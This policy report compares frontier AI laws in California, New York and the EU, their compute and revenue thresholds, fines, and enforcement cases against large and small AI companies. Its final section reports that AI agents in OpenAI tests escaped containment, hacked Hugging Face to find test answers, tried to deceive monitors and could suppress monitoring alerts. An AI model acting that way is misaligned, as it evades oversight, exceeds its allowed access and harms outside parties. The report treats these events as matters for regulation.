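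The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing certain things, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, and it did not cover a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

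### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely resembles SB 53. As amended in 2026, it has the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois has a frontier law too. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) says that SB 53 inspired the other two laws, and describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them.

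The EU's AI Act covers much smaller developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, such as keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines use 10<sup>23</sup> operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. At the price used earlier, that much computation costs about $140,000, which many small developers can afford. Providers who release a model openly are exempt from some of these duties.

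The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, test it against attack, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can also put a model in this category for other reasons, such as its capabilities or number of users.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (general-purpose models) |
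| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute line for the main safety duties | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Revenue line | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

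Besides fining a developer, the Commission can demand information and order the developer to withdraw a model from the European market. SB 53 grants no power to shut down a model or stop its release.

### Laws that also reach small companies

Other AI laws apply based on what a system is used for, however little computation went into it. The most important are the EU's rules for high-risk AI, which cover uses such as education and critical infrastructure. A ten-person company that sells software for grading exams would have to manage the software's risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system, even if the company built it on a frontier developer's model and never trained one itself.

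In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models were already in force, so for now the EU demands more of companies that train large models than of companies that sell high-risk products.

Once the high-risk rules apply, small companies will face lower maximum fines than large ones. For most violations, the maximum for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, while for a small company it is whichever is lower. A company with €2 million in revenue could therefore pay at most €60,000.

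The separate provision on general-purpose models has no such rule. The same company could in principle be fined €15 million, seven and a half times its annual revenue, over a model it trained. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would almost certainly never impose that much. Still, on paper, this part of the law for advanced models is harsher on a small developer than on a large one.

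California also has AI laws on other subjects, including companion chatbots, deepfakes, fraud and workers. Such laws must cover small companies to be of much use, because a small company can build a harmful chatbot on someone else's model. A developer exempt from SB 53 can still face an enforcement action over an ordinary product.

### What the maximum fines amount to

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $95,000 a minute. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation equals just over half an hour. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue comes to $1.5 billion, or about eleven days.

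The next table gives the maximum penalty for companies of different sizes, assuming that each has trained a model large enough to be covered and that a euro equals a dollar.

| Annual revenue | SB 53, one violation | Share of revenue | EU maximum | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | None | 0% | $15 million | 750% |
| $100 million | None | 0% | $15 million | 15% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | 0.1% | $30 million | 3% |
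| $50 billion | $1 million | 0.002% | $1.5 billion | 3% |

Because California's maximum fine is a fixed amount, it is the largest share of revenue for companies just over the revenue threshold. For a company with $501 million in revenue, the maximum is 0.2%, a hundred times the share for the $50 billion developer. Under the EU rule, the maximum is the same share of revenue for every company above €500 million, and the share rises steeply as revenue falls below that.

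The total under SB 53 could be higher, because the cap applies to each violation and the law doesn't define how to count them. The Attorney General could argue that each missing document or each model is a separate violation. It would take 1,500 violations to match the EU's $1.5 billion. If a court counted each day of non-compliance as a violation, the fines for a year could reach $365 million, or 0.73% of the developer's revenue. A court might well refuse to count that way, and fines could fall below the cap because the law ties each one to the severity of the violation.

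The EU is also unlikely to impose its maximum. The largest privacy fine in the previous section was about a quarter of what the law allowed. A quarter of the AI Act's maximum would be $375 million for the same developer, nearly the same as a year of daily fines under SB 53. The real difference between the two laws' penalties could therefore be much smaller than the headline figures suggest, though only the SB 53 figure depends on an untested reading of the statute.

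### Models below the compute threshold

The compute threshold may already miss many of the models lawmakers had in mind. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback. SB 53 also counts that stage, so Kaplan's figure is comparable to the law's threshold.

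This doesn't exempt Anthropic from the law. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, and under the definition it doesn't lose that status by releasing smaller models. Kaplan also said "most" models, not all. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the computation behind AI models, guesses in the same thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>.

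But most of the duties apply only to a company's frontier models. The framework must cover those models, the company must publish a report when it releases one, and the summaries it sends the state cover the risks of using them internally. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also refers to the developer's frontier models. If Anthropic releases a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, none of these SB 53 duties apply to that model. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with such models.

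SB 53's whistleblower protection is broader because it refers to "foundation models", a category with no compute threshold. An employee responsible for handling safety risks could therefore report a catastrophic danger from the smaller model and still be protected. But the employer must be a frontier developer, so SB 53 would not protect an employee who made the same report at a company that had never crossed the compute threshold for frontier developers.

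A large developer might also be liable for promises that go beyond what the law requires. The state can fine it for breaking its own framework, so a company that promised to test all its models might be fined for skipping a small one. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the promise is enforceable even though the law requires a framework only for frontier models. Whether or not that argument would succeed, the risk of a fine gives a cautious lawyer a reason to limit the framework to frontier models.

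Outsiders would struggle to find out which models are covered. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have usually been too high. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would put them well above the threshold. He lowered his estimates after the announcement. The public reports that SB 53 requires don't have to state how much computation a model used. In practice, the developer decides whether its model is covered, and the Attorney General may have no reason to question that decision.

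Even an honest developer could struggle to count the operations. The definition includes the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention computation used to produce training data. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, keeps it private, and uses its answers to train a second model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The law would cover the first model, and the state should receive summaries of the risks from its internal use. The second model, which the public would use, would probably need no report.

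### A small developer below every line

Better algorithms matter even more for companies that have never crossed the line. Nesov guesses that techniques that became available in 2026 cut the computation needed to train a model of a given capability to about a third. If a similar gain came every year, matching a model that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the start would take 10<sup>26</sup> after one year and about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> after four. At $140 million for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the model trained after four years would cost about $5 million. It would be below both the American and EU lines, though the original was well above them.

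Nesov doesn't assume four more years of threefold gains, which would be a large assumption. He and backslashN also disagree about how much the Anthropic figures matter. backslashN sees them as a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because small, unmonitored clusters of chips might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require. His estimates are informed guesses about figures that companies keep secret, but he is right that a fixed computation threshold is too high only if models below it can do serious harm.

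California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. Of the laws compared here, only the EU's lets an authority act on such a model without new legislation, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold. But the Commission would first have to learn that the model was dangerous, and a small developer with no duty to run safety tests may not know that itself.

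A small company can also take an openly released frontier model and remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Under SB 53, the result is still a frontier model, because the computation from the original training run counts toward its total. But the company did only a tiny part of that computation itself, so it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law. The EU's guidelines have a similar gap, because a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

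The exemption may still be justified. Most small developers couldn't cause a catastrophe if they tried, and safety paperwork would cost them a much larger share of their revenue than it costs a frontier developer. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's clear, narrow scope is one of its strengths. These are good reasons to exempt developers of weak models, but much weaker reasons to exempt a developer from penalties because its revenue is low, when its model is as dangerous as anyone else's.

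### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering companies by their research spending, whichever models they train, an approach known as entity-based regulation. Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case they published in 2025. If the law covered the whole company, it wouldn't matter whether a particular Claude model used slightly more or less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The company also couldn't avoid the rules by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers.

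Spending is also easier to check, because auditors already examine a company's accounts, while few people outside a lab can verify how much computation a training run used. Some of the worst risks arise from a company's conduct as a whole, such as poor security or careless internal use of unreleased models. And small developers would know well in advance that the rules didn't apply to them.

SB 53 is already partly entity-based because it uses a revenue threshold. A proposed California ballot initiative would go further. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature, it would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined as entities of a certain scale that do substantial AI research and development in the state. A Michigan bill would also use company spending as a criterion, according to the Reason Foundation.

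One objection to a spending threshold is that a company's budget is a weak indicator of how dangerous its models are. A small but highly capable developer would escape a $1 billion spending threshold even more easily than a compute threshold. A carmaker that spends $1 billion on driver assistance might be covered without training a general-purpose model. Companies would also argue about which spending on engineers and computers counts as AI research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, expresses scepticism about thresholds based on general measures of company size.

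Lawmakers could exclude the carmaker by, for example, counting only spending on general-purpose models. But any spending threshold low enough to cover the small developer would also cover many harmless companies. Entity-based rules would close the gap that large developers can use, because the rules would cover all their models. To close the gap for small developers, the law would also need a test of what a model can do, carried out by someone other than the developer.

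### Who can move the lines

In California, only the legislature can change the thresholds. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust its scope, according to the Assembly's analysis, but lawmakers removed that power. The California Department of Technology must instead recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A compute threshold meets the first test reasonably well because developers plan their training runs, but outsiders would struggle to verify how much compute a developer used. The European Commission can revise the EU's compute threshold without a new law, which is an advantage when algorithms improve this quickly.

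California may soon change much more than the thresholds. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI that designs its own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that all AI companies should have to follow baseline standards set by the state. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. In Congress, a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a federal minimum for AI rules.

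Standards for every company would cover the dangerous small developer that SB 53 misses, but also thousands of harmless ones. If each had to pay for the same independent tests as a frontier developer, the smallest would pay the largest share of their revenue, even if the state never fined any of them.

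## Whom have authorities acted against over AI so far?

Authorities have acted against both small and large AI companies. The early American cases were mostly against small companies, which usually settled for modest sums. In 2026 state attorneys general and the European Commission turned to the frontier developers, especially OpenAI, but most of those actions are still investigations or lawsuits and have not led to penalties.

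Most of these cases rest on consumer, privacy or securities law. By early December 2026, the Commission had only asked questions under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

### The main actions

The table covers the best-known public actions since March 2023. The last two rows concern AI safety law, and the others concern more general laws. The table omits many minor cases against sellers of bogus AI products, so the number of rows doesn't reflect how often each group faces an action.

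| Date | Authority | Target | Size | Law | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Italy's data regulator | OpenAI | Frontier developer | Privacy | ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for four weeks |
| March 2024 | SEC | Delphia and Global Predictions | Small | Securities | Settled for $400,000 in total |
| March 2024 | France's competition authority | Google | Frontier developer | Competition | Fined €250 million |
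| September 2024 | Dutch data regulator | Clearview AI | Small | Privacy | Fined €30.5 million |
| September 2024 | Federal Trade Commission | DoNotPay | Small | Consumer | Settled for $193,000 |
| September 2024 | Federal Trade Commission | Rytr | Small | Consumer | Settled without payment, order later set aside |
| October 2024 | SEC | Rimar Capital and two of its leaders | Small | Securities | Settled for $310,000 in fines |
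| December 2024 | Italy's data regulator | OpenAI | Frontier developer | Privacy | Fined €15 million, annulled in March 2026 |
| January 2025 | SEC | Presto Automation | Small, listed | Securities | Settled without a fine |
| May 2025 | Italy's data regulator | Luka, maker of Replika | Small | Privacy | Fined €5 million |
| January 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia | xAI | Frontier developer | Online content | Grok blocked for a few weeks |
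| January 2026 | California | xAI | Frontier developer | Consumer and deepfake | Investigation and cease-and-desist letter |
| January 2026 | European Commission | X | Large platform | Digital Services Act | Investigation opened |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Frontier developer | Consumer, negligence and others | Suit filed |
| October 2026 | Eight US states | OpenAI | Frontier developer | Consumer | Suits filed |
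| August 2026 | European Commission | More than 30 developers, not named | Unknown | AI Act | Information requests |
| October 2026 | European Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic | Frontier developers | AI Act | Further information requests |

### False claims about AI

The first American penalties were for false claims about AI rather than for building dangerous systems. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". Delphia paid $225,000 after falsely telling clients that it fed their personal data into its investment models, and Global Predictions paid $175,000 after calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. That October two leaders of Rimar Capital, which had raised money for a supposedly AI-driven trading business, agreed to fines totalling $310,000.

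Presto Automation, which sold voice systems for taking drive-through restaurant orders, was the first listed company to face such a case. It had suggested that its system removed the need for human order-takers, although people helped with most orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because the company cooperated.

The Federal Trade Commission announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases, in September 2024. Three were against companies that promised customers an income from online shops supposedly run with AI. The agency alleged that one of them, Ascend Ecom, had taken at least $25 million. It also accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

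Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce product reviews, and the agency objected that users could fill the internet with fake ones. Rytr was an unusual target because the agency did not accuse it of lying to its customers. It paid nothing but accepted an order not to offer a review-writing service. Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. That December the agency set the order aside, after the Trump administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to review its earlier AI cases. The agency concluded that the original complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

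In this case the agency let a small company off. But its reasoning helps frontier developers far more than it helps Rytr, because their models can write fake reviews and almost anything else. An agency that won't hold a toolmaker responsible for what its users might do is unlikely to bring a similar case against OpenAI.

These cases resemble the easy wins that Stigler expected agencies to pursue, because an investigator can compare a company's advertising with what it sells without access to a frontier model. The focus on small companies also has an innocent explanation, since they are the most likely to lie about having AI, while OpenAI has no need to. The cases were not trivial, as victims' losses could be large, but they are weak evidence of how the same agencies would treat a small developer and a large one that had both skipped a safety test.

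Federal agencies mostly sent large developers questions. In July 2023, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI a long list of questions about false statements by ChatGPT and the security of users' data, but it had brought no public charge by the end of 2025. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they protect children (PPC Land, 2026). They included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI and the much smaller Character Technologies. The orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, because the agency issued them under a power meant for studying an industry.

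Authorities have also charged individuals at small AI companies. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million for Nate, a shopping app that he said ran on AI. They allege that workers in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. Saniger founded the company and pitched it to investors himself, which makes the alleged conduct easier to tie to him.

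### Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on April 9, 2026, and sued on June 1. His office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman. It puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion, so the state is very unlikely to have chosen the company as a weak target.

Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, and that the chatbot encouraged suicides, helped people plan mass shootings and collected children's data without their parents' consent. PPC Land reports ten counts, all under state law, including unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida wants damages, repayment of profits, and court orders requiring parental consent for users under 13 and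 barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety.

Florida alleges, among other things, that OpenAI had planned months of safety testing for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, but cut it to about a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google announcement. If a court accepts that consumer law can punish this, states could challenge rushed testing without a frontier AI law, however much computation the model used. But Florida still has to show that OpenAI misled or harmed people. A consumer case would be much harder to bring over a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone and whose developer had made no promises about it.

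The maximum civil penalty is $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. The total could still far exceed $1 million, because a consumer product can produce a separate violation for every customer. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state. If a court found one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million, equal to the maximum for 200 violations of SB 53. OpenAI will certainly dispute any such count.

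Suing Altman personally is also unusual, since authorities rarely pursue the chief executive of a large company. Florida's claim is civil, so he can't go to prison over it. The state says he personally decided which ChatGPT features went into production. It will have to prove that he took part in the wrongdoing, not just that he ran the company.

On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Their attorneys general also allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

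These suits are good evidence that size does not protect a developer from being sued. Most state attorneys general are elected, and a case against the maker of the world's best-known chatbot gets far more attention than one against an obscure start-up. Florida also has help from lawyers at a private firm, Keller Postman, who are among its counsel. The suits don't yet show that a state can make a frontier developer pay. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true, and the 29 states that settled with Meta in 2026 had begun investigating it five years earlier.

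### Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making sexualised images of real people, including children, and posting them on X, the social network that belongs to the same group. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days and restored access to it a few weeks later.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on January 14. The same day, X announced limits on Grok's editing of images of real people. Two days later Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, which demands that a company stop specified conduct but is not itself a penalty. Bad publicity and the blocks in Asia had already put xAI under pressure, so the change can't be attributed to California alone. Still, X changed the product in weeks, far less time than any fine against a large company has taken.

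The European Commission opened its own case later that month under the Digital Services Act. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, according to Euronews (2026). X had been fined €120 million the month before, but for other matters, such as misleading verification badges.

### Italy's two fines

Italy's data regulator, the Garante, has acted against a small developer and a large one under the same law and over similar complaints, so its cases are the closest available to a fair comparison. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop using Italians' data. Two months later it gave OpenAI the same order, days after a leak of ChatGPT users' information. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check.

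The fines came much later. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI, mainly for training on personal data without a proper legal basis and for failing to keep children out. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine on Luka, a smaller company, for much the same failings. OpenAI's case took about 21 months and Luka's about 27, so the Garante was not slower with the richer company.

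Luka, the smaller company, almost certainly got the heavier fine relative to its size. OpenAI's fine was about 0.4% of its 2024 revenue of roughly $3.7 billion. Luka would have needed revenue of more than $1 billion for its fine to be as light, and its revenue is far below that. The GDPR's maximum for a company of Luka's size is a fixed €20 million, so some of this difference comes from how the law sets fines, not from favouritism. OpenAI also had more success afterwards, when a court in Rome suspended its fine in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

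OpenAI gained another advantage by opening a European headquarters in Dublin. The Garante passed the file to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which now takes the lead on any violations that continued. A company with no office in the EU has no lead regulator, so every national authority can fine it separately. Clearview AI, a small American company that sells facial recognition searches to police, had no EU office. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

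Clearview, which was fined €90 million, is the main exception to the idea that small AI companies face small fines. The fine is severe only if regulators can collect it, and they have struggled to because Clearview has no offices or known assets in Europe to seize. The company also says European law doesn't apply to it.

### The EU's first questions under the AI Act

The Commission began questioning large companies about generative AI more than two years before it could enforce the AI Act against model developers. In March 2024 it used the Digital Services Act to ask eight platforms and search engines, including Google Search, Facebook and TikTok, how they were reducing the technology's risks, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information on generative AI and targeted advertising*. Microsoft's Bing did not answer, and in May the Commission gave it ten days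 to reply or risk sanctions, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context*.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Until then it relied on meetings with developers, which the Commission still calls its "first tool of choice". In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the summary of their training data that the law requires (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026).

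The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office asked two sets of questions.

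The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some developers didn't receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

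The Commission sent the copyright questions to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Some news reports merged these with the safety questions, making it sound as if the Commission were questioning more than 30 companies about safety. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), for example, reports more than 30 requests, mostly about safety and copyright. The Commission has not said which companies received either set of questions.

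On this account, the Commission chose which companies to question about copyright based on what they had failed to do, not their size. The safety questions are harder to judge. Sparing developers that already talk to the regulator sensibly avoids asking for the same information twice, but it could favour large companies, because a frontier developer can afford staff in Brussels to keep up that contact and a small one usually can't. Credit for compliance programmes favours large companies in the same way in American criminal cases.

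Close contact with regulators did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from formal action for long. In July both companies disclosed that AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. Both told the Commission before the news became public, according to officials quoted by Euronext, and later handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October.

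The October questions were more specific than the August ones. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies may argue that the Act exempts research, including the tests in which the hacks occurred.

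An information request is the mildest formal step the Commission can take, but companies have to answer it. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. In September, the Commission's spokesman pointed out that it can also evaluate a model itself, order specific changes and, in extreme cases, have the model withdrawn or recalled (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to use all of these powers. They also argue in their open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the EU needs its own means of checking what developers tell it. The lack of such checks is a serious weakness of information requests, because the Commission is asking companies for evidence against themselves and often can't tell what they have left out.

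A fine is probably a long way off. The rules for evaluations and fines, which took effect on August 10, let a company see the Commission's file and respond to its preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. For AI systems built into large platforms or sold by the developer of the underlying model, a draft published in October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). These long limits suggest that officials do not expect quick cases.

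### Size, sanctions and speed

All seven entries for small companies in the table ended in a settlement or a fine, though the Federal Trade Commission later withdrew its order against Rytr. Of the eight entries for large companies outside the AI Act, four led to a sanction, one of which the Rome court annulled, and the other four are investigations and suits. This fits the view that small companies give in while large ones fight, but most of the large companies' cases are newer, so the gap may narrow as the courts decide them.

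Measured in money, enforcement fell more heavily on a large company. The American settlements in the table add up to $903,000 in payments and fines. France's competition authority fined Google about 300 times as much in a single case, partly because Google had trained its chatbot on news publishers' work without telling them. Google did not contest the facts. The fine was for breaking promises to publishers, not for unsafe AI, and equaled about 0.09% of its parent company's revenue in the previous year.

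Authorities have banned products from large companies as well as small ones. Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia each temporarily cut off a frontier developer's product, and these were the fastest sanctions on any large company in the table. Each ban ended after the company changed the product or promised to. A short suspension seems to get a large developer to respond much sooner than a fine it can appeal for years, although these three cases involved visible harm and a demand the company could meet quickly.

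None of this gives a rate of enforcement per violation, partly because large developers have many more users. Suppose two chatbots are equally safe, with one user in ten million suffering serious, reported harm each week. A chatbot with a billion weekly users would produce 100 reports a week, while one with 100,000 would produce about one every two years. Attorneys general would probably sue the large developer and might never hear of the small one. They would be right to start where the most people get hurt, but that would not mean they were stricter with large companies.

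The bias is reversed for violations that stay inside a company, such as a skipped safety test. The cases also involve different laws and very different conduct, so a total would count a falsely advertised "robot lawyer" the same as a chatbot alleged to have encouraged suicide.

The copyright questions may be the only case where someone could compare how often small and large developers are questioned. Outsiders can see which developers, large or small, haven't published the required summary of their training data. If the Commission named the companies it wrote to, anyone could check whether small developers without a summary were more likely to get a letter than large ones.

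## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about enforcing frontier AI law?

California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed that its AI agents had hacked another firm, which is quick for a case against such a large company. But the state sued under two older, more general laws. It had already concluded that SB 53, California's law for frontier developers, did not require OpenAI to report the hack.

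### The hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a research environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. AI agents running on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

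OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened. It told the public on July 21. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

### Why the law did not require a report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the state said the hack did not meet the threshold, Pho reports. Under the statute, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported injuries from the hack.

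A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state could have made this argument, since it later accused OpenAI's models of trying to deceive their monitors. But its narrower reading was reasonable, because the argument would have required it to connect the theft of some test answers to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

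The injury requirement works poorly for software that can break into other people's computers. Suppose the same flaw lets agents escape a test environment twice. The first time they copy five datasets, and the second time they disable a hospital's systems and a patient dies. Only the second escape clearly has to be reported, although a report of the first would have given the state a chance to prevent the second.

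State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the hack, Wiener said Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

### The investigation and the lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on September 30, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

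The state sued on November 16. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

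The suit names OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company it controls, and uses two legal theories. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. But the state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the hack that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying at a press conference that companies must not "build or test things that can hurt people" unless they have suitable protections in place.

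The second theory is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community or a large number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet. This theory lets the state act against a continuing danger as well as a past breach. OpenAI can reply that the danger has passed, because in August it said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. But the state notes in its complaint that in October OpenAI reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

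California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, or about four minutes of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. The total would be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The profits are harder to estimate because OpenAI was testing these models, not selling them.

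The state also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. These orders probably matter more than the money, because a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its most capable models, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it ignored them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He has a point. Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued five frontier developers under the same law. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites reports that several of these companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. If those reports are correct, California has sued over a small fraction of the events.

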